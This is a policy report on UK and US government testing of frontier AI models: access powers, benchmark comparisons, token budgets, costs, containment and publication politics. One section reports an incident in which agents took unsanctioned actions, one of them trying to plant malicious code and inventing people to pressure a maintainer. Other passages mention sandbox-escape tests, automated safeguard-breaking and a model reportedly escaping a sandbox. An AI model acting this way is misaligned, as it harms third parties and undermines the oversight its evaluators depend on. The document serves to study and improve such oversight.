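The European Commission already has a legal right to access models. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model when a developer's documents are not enough to show whether the model complies, or when it is investigating systemic risks. It can require access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a company that refuses. But the Act applies to models that developers put on the European market, so the power is less useful for models that have not been released.

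### Testing open-weight models without consent

The American framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), but the American centre can still test them once their weights are public. By then, nobody can recall the weights or stop users from removing the safeguards, so a worrying result can only warn defenders.

Having the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, allowed the centre's staff to assess it on rented cloud processors in April 2026. They used the developer's recommended settings and first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science test, to check that they had set the model up properly. Then they ran nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

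To combine the results, the centre borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures. The chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty should succeed half the time. The centre gave the five fields equal weight and converted the abilities to a scale on which an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

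NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts the model about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a lag of about two months. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 100% |
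| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 79% |
| Translating software between languages (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Hard cyber challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

The three large gaps are on tests for which DeepSeek had not reported results. The abstract reasoning tasks and PortBench are not public, which makes them hard for developers to train on but also prevents outsiders from checking the centre's results. The centre also estimated the cyber score from a subset of the tasks. Eight months is a reasonable summary of the lag if the five fields are weighted equally, but the lag would be shorter for a user who cared mainly about mathematics.

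The British institute measured the cyber gap separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Each model had five attempts at 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's model matched one released five months before it. Both did worse on a longer simulated attack, "The Last Ones", where GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but staff got round this by retrying.

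Price may matter as much as the lag. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model, although a weaker model needs more attempts and may never get past a particular step. The institute thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

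#### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American bodies published a joint assessment on 23 July. They could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, so testing early meant accepting limited access, even though Moonshot planned to release the weights.

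The ExploitBench test has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code it chose on the target, while the strongest models did so on about 20 tasks. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts (a 95% interval of 2% to 40%). Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks. Moonshot later released the model's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

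#### Are the comparisons fair?

The American centre belongs to a department that promotes American industry, and it publishes rankings of Chinese competitors. It titled an earlier report *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* and opened it with the ways DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones. A reader might reasonably suspect that officials chose the tests to suit the conclusion.

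The centre responds in the V4 report that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also published findings that favoured DeepSeek. The earlier report had listed cost among the Chinese models' weaknesses, but V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The British institute's separate cyber tests also found DeepSeek behind, though by less. This evidence makes a rigged result unlikely, but it does not settle which comparisons should be emphasised.

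The Kimi K3 assessment is more open to criticism on that point. Its main message, that the model performs "significantly below" the newest frontier models, is true. But Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps on the same simulated network, compared with Kimi K3's 17, so on this test an open model had caught up with a leading closed one in about five months. That is probably the more useful finding for defenders. The comparison of safeguards is also incomplete. Evaluators turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability and noted that the public versions keep them on, but the assessment does not report how well those safeguards would have resisted the same requests.

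### Whether dependence softens the findings

A government tester that embarrasses a developer risks losing access to the next model, because the developer can refuse with few consequences. To keep access, staff could tone down a report, delay it or leave out a result. Many of them have also worked for the companies they now test. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up Anthropic equity to direct the American centre but lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials were concerned about his links to Anthropic.

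The British institute has nevertheless published findings that developers would not have chosen to publicise. In February 2026 it described an automated way to break the safeguards of the best-defended models. Its July report on cheating and its September report on GPT-6 Astra were also unflattering, although OpenAI had given the institute access to Astra before release. In October it examined why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack during the institute's July incident.

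These reports are better evidence of independence than the institute's evaluations of what models can do. A finding that a model is the first to complete a difficult cyber-attack is alarming, but it also makes the model look capable, which benefits its developer. The developer gets no such benefit from a finding that its model attacks targets outside its instructions.

The American record is harder to judge because the public has seen few of the more than 40 evaluations that the centre had completed by May 2026. NIST's list of the centre's updates shows that its recent published assessments have concentrated on DeepSeek's models, which it could test without the developer's permission. Developers' wishes could explain why the centre has published less about American models, but so could secrecy or the administration's own preferences.

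Published criticism cannot show what a tester left out. The British institute's staff already preregister their tests, so it could make omissions easier to check by releasing those plans after the model's launch, with secret details removed. Outsiders could then see which planned results never appeared. On present evidence, dependence does not prevent criticism in Britain, but whether it affects timing or omissions remains untested. Press accounts of the Mythos 5.1 refusal point to the White House's request and do not suggest that Anthropic was retaliating for a critical report.

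## Compute, staff and secure infrastructure for in-house testing

A government team with access to a model still has to pay to run it, and that has become more expensive as models have improved. Strong agents may work for hours and succeed near the end, while weak ones get stuck early and reveal little if left running. Staff testing strong agents therefore have to set longer tasks and allow more tokens for each attempt.

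The tests also need many attempts, because ten leave a wide margin of error, as results from the simulated network "The Last Ones" showed. Halving that margin takes about four times as many attempts and costs about four times as much.

### How the token limit changes the result

Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on a task, which testers usually count in tokens. Every test limits it. Until late 2025 the limit made little difference in cyber tests, since most models stopped making progress well before they reached it. That had changed by March 2026, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on some of its private tasks, and Irregular, a private evaluator, ran a similar experiment with up to 1,000 turns. Models cannot take in that much text at once, so AISI used software that compressed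 the earlier history. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In the institute's hypothetical example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. Gaining another 5.4 points would require doubling the budget again, to 100 million tokens per attempt.

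In a larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same was true outside cyber-security. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks and added earlier data from two of the institute's cyber tests. Each model attempted each public task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In five attempts the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it received only confirmation that the software had saved its answer.

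The benefit of going beyond the usual budget varied a great deal:

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Limit in the study | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
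| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

For benchmarks with a range of usual budgets, the gain is measured from the top of the range. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for general readers, reports a larger gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks because it measures from 1 million tokens. Both figures can be right, but the 25% figure describes what a tester with an unusually tight budget would miss.

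The mathematics result is less certain than it looks. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so an average gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems per model. The scoring was also generous, because a model got credit if any of its answers was correct, even when it could not identify which one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. This is less of a problem in cyber tests, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked.

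To decide whether a limit was high enough, McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast the score y was still rising when the tokens ran out:

g = (y(limit) − y(limit ÷ 2)) ÷ log₁₀ 2

The result, g, is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a score rises from 40% to 43% over the second half of the budget, g is 3 ÷ 0.301, or about 10. The researchers treated a g below 1 as weak growth. All ten models they checked on the institute's short cyber tasks were above that threshold at 50 million tokens, so the models had not reached their limit even with this budget.

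Newer models gained more from a large token budget than older ones, mostly because they could solve harder tasks and did so more consistently. They did not always use fewer tokens. Testing with a low fixed limit can therefore understate newer models' abilities more than older ones', which distorts estimates of how fast models are improving.

The summary for general readers, published in July 2026, measured this distortion with the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Across the previous year's models, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, so a horizon that doubled every four months at the lower limit would double every two and a half months at the higher one (4 ÷ 1.6).

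The 14-hour figure should be treated with caution because the test suite has so few tasks of that length. In May the AI Security Institute said it kept the 2.5-million limit because success rates without it were too high to calculate a horizon. The July estimates use a statistical method that can calculate one even when success rates are that high, but they probably depend more on the method than the low-budget estimates do. It is safer to conclude that the low limit understates recent progress than to say exactly by how much.

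### How expensive the tests could become

AISI warned in the July summary that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", and asked whether cheaper runs could predict the results of long ones. Its reason for concern is a relationship between human time and tokens. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, the institute took the cheapest successful attempt by any model. The tokens needed grew roughly as a power of the time a skilled person would take:

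tokens ∝ (human time)ᵇ, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes twice as long needs twice the tokens if b is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if b is 0.7.

The institute also gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. These are hard to reconcile with the formula, which allows at most a 60-fold increase from a minute to an hour. No model completed "The Last Ones", a task that would take a person 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. At that rate, a 40-hour task would need around 60 million, far less than a billion. But on MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. The number of tokens needed for a week-long test is therefore uncertain by a factor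 of ten or more.

A worked example gives a sense of the sums involved. The cost of a round of tests is

tokens per attempt × attempts per model × number of models × price per token

The estimates below assume a price of $1 per million tokens, averaged over everything the model reads and writes. Two published figures suggest this is reasonable. The $85 run of "The Last Ones" with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.85 per million tokens if it used the full 100 million. The most expensive run in the March study cost just under $60, or just under $1.20 per million if it used all 50 million. The first two rows follow the design of the institute's cyber data, with 71 tasks, five attempts at each and ten models. The third row uses a hypothetical suite of 50 very long tasks, with ten attempts at each.

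| Test | Tokens per attempt | Attempts per model | Models | Total at $1 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks, low limit | 2.5 million | 355 | 10 | $8,875 |
| Short tasks, high limit | 50 million | 355 | 10 | $177,500 |
| Very long tasks | 1 billion | 500 | 5 | $2.5 million |

These totals assume that every attempt uses its whole allowance. Many finish early, and the average run in the March study cost about $10. At that average, the second row would fall to $35,500. The example also leaves out the cost of failed set-ups, trial runs to find good prompts, and the models that mark answers or read transcripts. Newer models may cost more per token.

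Even so, for most governments the price of tokens is not yet the obstacle to testing. A wealthy state can easily afford the costs in the first two rows. The third, which covers only one suite, would take a quarter of the American centre's $10 million for fiscal 2026.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

Evaluators can also spend less by making fewer attempts. Most set the same number of attempts for every task in advance and keep to it even when a model has failed the first eight times or succeeded every time. The institute's free program optstop checks the results as they arrive and stops the test when more data would add little. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* explains the statistics behind it.

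The program tracks a credible interval, the range in which the model's true success rate probably lies. It does so for each task and for the whole group of tasks, using a model that lets results on one task inform the estimate for others. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, it ends sampling under either of two rules:

- **Precision:** the interval has become narrower than a target the evaluator set beforehand.
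- **Stabilisation:** the interval has stopped changing, so further attempts are unlikely to narrow it.

If neither condition holds, testing continues to the planned end. Early stopping is riskiest when success is rare, because one success in hundreds of attempts at a dangerous task may be the most important finding. The program therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. Evaluators who distrust the program can first run it on a finished test, or set it to report what it would have stopped without stopping anything.

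The main trial in *Knowing When to Stop* used 200 questions with ten attempts at each, or 2,000 attempts in all. The program cut between 57% and 97% of these attempts across nine settings, which combined three kinds of scoring with weak, middling and strong performance. The conclusions matched those of the full runs. With a 57% cut, the $2.5 million suite in the example would cost about $1.1 million.

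A government should not count on that saving, though. The trial used public benchmarks such as school-competition mathematics and science questions, where attempts are short enough to repeat many times. A test with three attempts per task has much less to cut, as the institute acknowledges. The program also reduces only the number of attempts, and agent tests are expensive because each attempt is long. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reaches a similar conclusion about another method. Keeping only tasks of middling difficulty makes agent tests two to three and a half times cheaper, while methods for simple question sets can make those tests 100 to 200 times cheaper.

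To help decide how long attempts should run, Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high at very low token limits because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again when extra tokens only prolong attempts that would fail anyway. AISI suggests setting the limit near the point where the cost per success is lowest. This is a sensible way to plan a budget, but a well-funded attacker may not care about value for money, so staff should sometimes test beyond that point when assessing what such an attacker could achieve.

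### Buying tokens and hosting models

All of these sums are for models that testers reach through an interface, where the developer owns the machines and the tester normally pays per token. To host an open-weight model, a government team has to rent or own enough processors to hold all the model's parameters in memory, and it needs engineers to keep them running. The team pays for the machines even when they are idle. Its cost per token is the hourly cost of the machines divided by the tokens they process in an hour, so it doubles if they are idle half the time.

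Hosting a model in-house makes financial sense for a team that runs many attempts at once. For an occasional test whose prompts are not secret, it may be cheaper to pay a company that already hosts the model.

This difference affects how useful Britain's public computers are to the institute. AISI has priority access to shared computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, through the national AI Research Resource and the exascale supercomputing programme, but it cannot spend that sum. It can use the facilities for its own research and to host open-weight models. They don't help it test closed models such as Claude, which run on machines chosen by the developer, so even a country with excellent supercomputers needs money to test most frontier models.

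### British and American budgets

The British institute states that it has £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. MeriTalk reported that Congress agreed on $55 million for NIST's AI research in fiscal 2026, including up to $10 million to expand the American centre. Assuming $1.30 to the pound, the British budget is about $86 million, nearly nine times the maximum for the American centre's expansion.

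The comparison is rough because the £66 million also pays for policy staff and research, while the American centre can draw on the rest of NIST. With only the $10 million, and at the British rate of up to £660,000 per technical employee, the centre could support about a dozen technical employees. That it has completed more than 40 evaluations suggests that it had other help or that many of the tests were small. The budget deal also directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese capabilities and foreign models, which may partly explain why the centre has published so much about DeepSeek.

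Congress has considered giving the centre more money. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre permanently in law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. An authorisation permits spending, but Congress must still provide the money in a separate budget law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called the bill's figure "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a larger sum but worried that settling the amount then would endanger the bill.

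The higher figure would have put the American centre slightly ahead of the British institute. By November, *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a report from the news aggregator Head Topics, still put the American centre's annual funding at $10 million. It also reported that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, problems that more money alone would not have solved.

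### Hiring people who can run the tests

When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to lead Britain's AI taskforce, the science and technology department had one AI researcher, he recalled in a post for the AI Security Institute. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and has since passed 100. It describes itself as "like a startup in the government" and has recruited from universities, non-profit laboratories and AI companies.

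Staff have to replace their most difficult tests within months as models solve them, and a larger token budget is no substitute for that work. Models began to complete "The Last Ones" in April 2026. The institute has since built a series of harder networks with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, and two OpenAI models have already solved the hardest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

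Governments compete for such staff with companies that can offer higher salaries and shares. Ordinary civil-service pay scales make it hard to match these offers, so agencies often need special permission to hire specialists outside them. Obernolte's bill limits how many "critical technical experts" the American centre may hire. He proposed an amendment to remove the limit, but again withdrew it because he did not know the right number. If the limit stays, a larger budget could pay for more computing and outside contracts, but the centre might still have too few people to design tests and interpret the results. Recruits from AI companies may also have to give up shares, as Collin Burns did.

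### Keeping the tests contained

Secure infrastructure is a separate cost from tokens and evaluators' salaries. Someone has to build isolated machines, control their connections, watch the agents and stop a run if necessary. The British institute's incident of July 2026, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, showed how serious a gap in these safeguards can be.

The UK AI Security Institute traced 17 of the unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

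The agents used internet access that staff had deliberately allowed so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to AISI's list of updates, the institute had already released a test in March of whether agents can escape their sandboxes, and three weeks before the incident it described using frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform. Both projects looked for weaknesses in the barrier, but these agents did not break out of the sandbox.

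The institute was also slow to detect the behaviour, which began on 25 July. The security team noticed it only on the 28th, when general monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour. The institute was not monitoring the evaluation itself, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

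After the incident the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, about nine weeks later, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work. With help from the NCSC, the institute had made the changes to internet access, live monitoring and test design that it promised after the incident. It called this the first phase, so some testing was still on hold and more security work remained. In August the institute had also promised to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

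These protections can make the tests less realistic. A real attacker can use the whole internet, while an agent may fail a test only because it cannot download a common tool. The institute therefore controls individual connections instead of cutting them all, which takes more engineering. Longer attempts add to the work, because an agent with 100 million tokens has more time to find an unintended route than one with 2.5 million, and a person or an automated system has to monitor it throughout.

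## Who uses government test results

Neither the British institute nor the American centre can stop a developer from releasing a model, so a finding has an effect only if someone else acts on it. The developer can fix a flaw. Another part of government can prepare defences or restrict the model under other legal powers. If the testers publish, customers, researchers and legislators can use the finding too. Most communication between testers, developers and ministries is private, so the effects are hard to trace.

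### Developers

Companies usually publish a model card or system card with each new model, describing its abilities, the tests it went through and its known weaknesses. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found.

This is good evidence that the findings reached the developers, who thought them worth publishing, but weaker evidence of what changed as a result. A company may fix a flaw, make it harder to exploit or accept it, and its own staff might have found the same flaw soon afterwards. To trace the effect properly, outsiders would need to see the original finding, the fix and a second test of the fixed model. AISI has had continuing security collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI since at least September 2025, which give its staff a chance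 to run that second test.

The same cards list no vulnerabilities from the American centre. Transformer takes this as a sign that the British institute is better at the work. That may be right, but the centre could also have reported flaws privately or found some it had to keep secret. OpenAI seems to value the centre, since it called in early June 2026 for the government to strengthen it. But a company might also want a strong federal tester because it prefers that to stricter regulation.

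A government tester that cannot block a release can still put pressure on a developer if it is free to publish its results. If the company ignores a serious flaw, customers and journalists may read about it in a government report a few weeks later.

### Other parts of government

In Britain the clearest example is AISI's work with the NCSC, the cyber-defence agency. The NCSC advises companies and public bodies on protecting their systems, so it can turn a finding about what attackers could do into advice for defenders. In September 2025 the two bodies looked at whether the software industry's practice for reporting security flaws would work for AI safeguards. In that practice, a researcher tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. In spring 2026 AISI shared further work with the NCSC on how defenders could use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers.

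The visible result of the tests is advice and shared research, but no one can trace whether these have made any hospital or bank safer. The NCSC was telling organisations to install security updates promptly long before AI models could attack a network, and if an organisation now installs them faster, no record links that decision to a test of Mythos.

The institute also has personal links to decision-makers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director. A worrying result can therefore reach the prime minister's office quickly, although the public would not normally learn of it.

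The best-documented American case shows that a tester may have little influence even when the government acts. The administration told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The two sides then negotiated in private for 18 days. According to CyberScoop, senators later complained that officials had cited a secret national security concern that turned out to be a narrow finding about a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards.

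A test result of some kind seems to have led the government to restrict two leading models, but it is unclear who produced it. The American centre appears to have tested one of them days before it went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence. Nobody in the federal government is legally required to listen to the centre. The Commerce Department formally made the decision after a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

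Governments can use test results to decide which AI models to buy, even when they cannot block a model. NIST lists an agreement under which the centre helps the General Services Administration, the main federal purchasing agency, evaluate AI during procurement for a service called USAi. The agreement makes clear who would use the findings and for which decision, but neither agency has shown publicly that a test result changed a purchase.

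### The public

The use of published findings is easier to trace because readers cite them. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee concerned with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in August 2026. He quoted the joint British and American finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyber-attacks, and asked how the department would respond and how it planned to prevent cyber incidents involving future Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). He also cited a report that Kimi K3 had since escaped from an outside tester's sandbox.

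The finding gave a legislator a specific question to put to a minister, which a secret report could not have done. There is no sign that it changed policy. No one knows how many companies rejected Kimi K3 because of the assessment, or how many chose it because it performed nearly as well as American models at a lower price.

### Reasons to publish and to withhold

Outsiders can spot weaknesses in a government test only if the testers publish their method. In the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), computer scientist Sayash Kapoor says that a test that checks only whether an AI agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way. The article compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which government researchers crash cars into walls and share the results with the public.

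There is also a conservative case for publishing. In a letter to the White House, Republican senator Ted Budd asked it to let the American centre publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers build on the work and help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also supported a larger role for the NSA, so he did not think secrecy in some areas ruled out publishing in others.

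One reason to withhold test results is security. A detailed account of how a model helped with a cyber-attack or a biological weapon could help someone repeat it. Attackers can learn where to look even from a short notice that a safeguard has failed, and the developer may not have a fix yet. The other reason is to keep the trust of developers, who give access voluntarily. A company is likely to share more if it knows that an embarrassing result will not appear on a government website the next day.

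Both arguments are stronger against publishing details, or publishing early, than against publishing at all. A tester can name the model and state the risk without releasing the prompts, and can give the developer time to respond before publishing. The British institute publishes even in sensitive fields. In October 2026 it released two studies on biology, one of which tested whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited information. The public cannot know what the institute held back, but its example is evidence that a government tester need not choose between full disclosure and silence.

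### The American centre's names, mandate and directors

Since 2025, the United States has made it less certain that government testing will last. The first change was mostly one of language. In June 2025 Lutnick dropped the word "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name and complained that others had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that the body's main job was much the same. It would still evaluate models, deal with companies on the government's behalf and work on voluntary standards.

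The mandate now has a different emphasis. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* tells the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also tells the centre to assess foreign competitors' systems, look for hidden behaviour in them and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The centre can still test American models rigorously, but it is also supposed to help American companies compete.

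The second renaming, in autumn 2026, probably had even less to do with the work. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, President Trump had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, and the new name follows that order.

Leadership has been a more serious problem. In April 2026, the administration changed its mind about Collin Burns as director of its main AI testing body after four days, but accounts differ on how he lost the job. MeriTalk relays a Washington Post report that the administration asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) describes him as still going through the hiring process when the Commerce Department chose Fall instead. A department official said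 only that it had decided to go in another direction.

Fall resigned in July after about three months. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that the Commerce Department confirmed his departure and named NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as acting head. Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House had pushed Fall out too, but elsewhere says he resigned. Raman still held both jobs in November.

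An acting head who also runs all of NIST can keep tests running, but has a harder time building relationships with developers or arguing with cabinet members about a model.

### What the centre stopped publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Trump's executive order of 2 June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the newspaper's account. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The reason was concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The centre was to keep testing and to share its results with other agencies.

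The centre released two assessments of Chinese models after the reported instruction, although later accounts often say it stopped publishing altogether. The first, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), came out on 17 July, nine days after staff finished it. It found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from the previous December, and that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits. GLM-5.2 also seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting hijacking attempts. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed six days later.

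After that, the public assessments seem to have stopped. In late November the centre's page still featured the July report on GLM-5.2 as news, and the Associated Press wrote that month that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

On 16 October 2026, the NIST centre, the NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for developers and evaluators whose AI agents take serious actions that nobody told them to take. One is to share information about incidents publicly. The document drew partly on the centre's experience of testing frontier models, so test results can reach the public indirectly, as advice.

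The centre kept testing and issuing guidance. It published two assessments of Chinese models in July and had apparently published no more by late November. Even before June it had published little about individual American models, so the instruction restricted a kind of publication that was already rare.

Security concerns do not fully explain this pattern. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its safeguards, so publishing its usefulness for cyber-attacks is at least as risky as publishing the same finding about a closed American model. The need to keep developers' trust is a better explanation, because the centre can test a Chinese open-weight model without anyone's consent. The administration's rivalry with China could also explain the pattern, and no official has publicly given enough detail to show which explanation is right.

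The key findings on GLM-5.2 cover capability, safeguards and security but not propaganda or censorship, and none of these accounts easily explains the omission. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and, where appropriate, to publish the results. Khanna complained that the centre had stopped doing so. Publishing such results would hardly help an attacker and would not upset an American developer.

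Khanna's letter of 13 August asked Lutnick to justify the changes of director, the limits on publication and the removal of material about the centre's testing agreements from a government website. Transformer had reported that the Commerce Department took down its section on the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May without saying why. On 4 August, five Senate Democrats had asked the administration about its unclear standards for deciding when a model threatens national security, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Khanna asked for answers by 1 September, and two months later the centre still had no permanent director.

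### Closer to the White House

In October control over the centre began to shift to the White House. The administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials there, according to a report by The Information that CNA carried through Reuters. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help run the centre. In November two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions, so the exact arrangement remains uncertain.

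A White House official told The Information that the reason for the transfer was poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. The dispute over Mythos 5 and Fable 5 supports this argument, because the centre had technical knowledge but the people with influence over the decision were elsewhere. If its staff had worked with those people every day, the centre's findings might have counted for more. Supporters also hope that the president's attention will bring the centre more money, though it had not done so by November.

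Critics fear that political staff could change a finding or withhold it to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter to be handled in secret, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. There is no public evidence that anyone in the White House has altered a test result, but there is reason for concern because Cairncross had reportedly helped order the halt to publication and was then due to supervise some of the officials whose work it affected.

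He served only briefly before the administration replaced him in November with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, as Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reported. His replacement shows a practical risk of informal arrangements, since access to the White House through one official may be of little use once that official leaves. The centre had also already had three heads since April, counting Raman.

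A testing institute can be close to political leaders and still publish critical results. The British institute has continued to publish unflattering reports about American models since it moved to the centre of government. British ministers have less to lose from such reports because most of the companies concerned are American. An institute that tested its own country's leading companies from inside the prime minister's office would find it harder to publish unflattering results.

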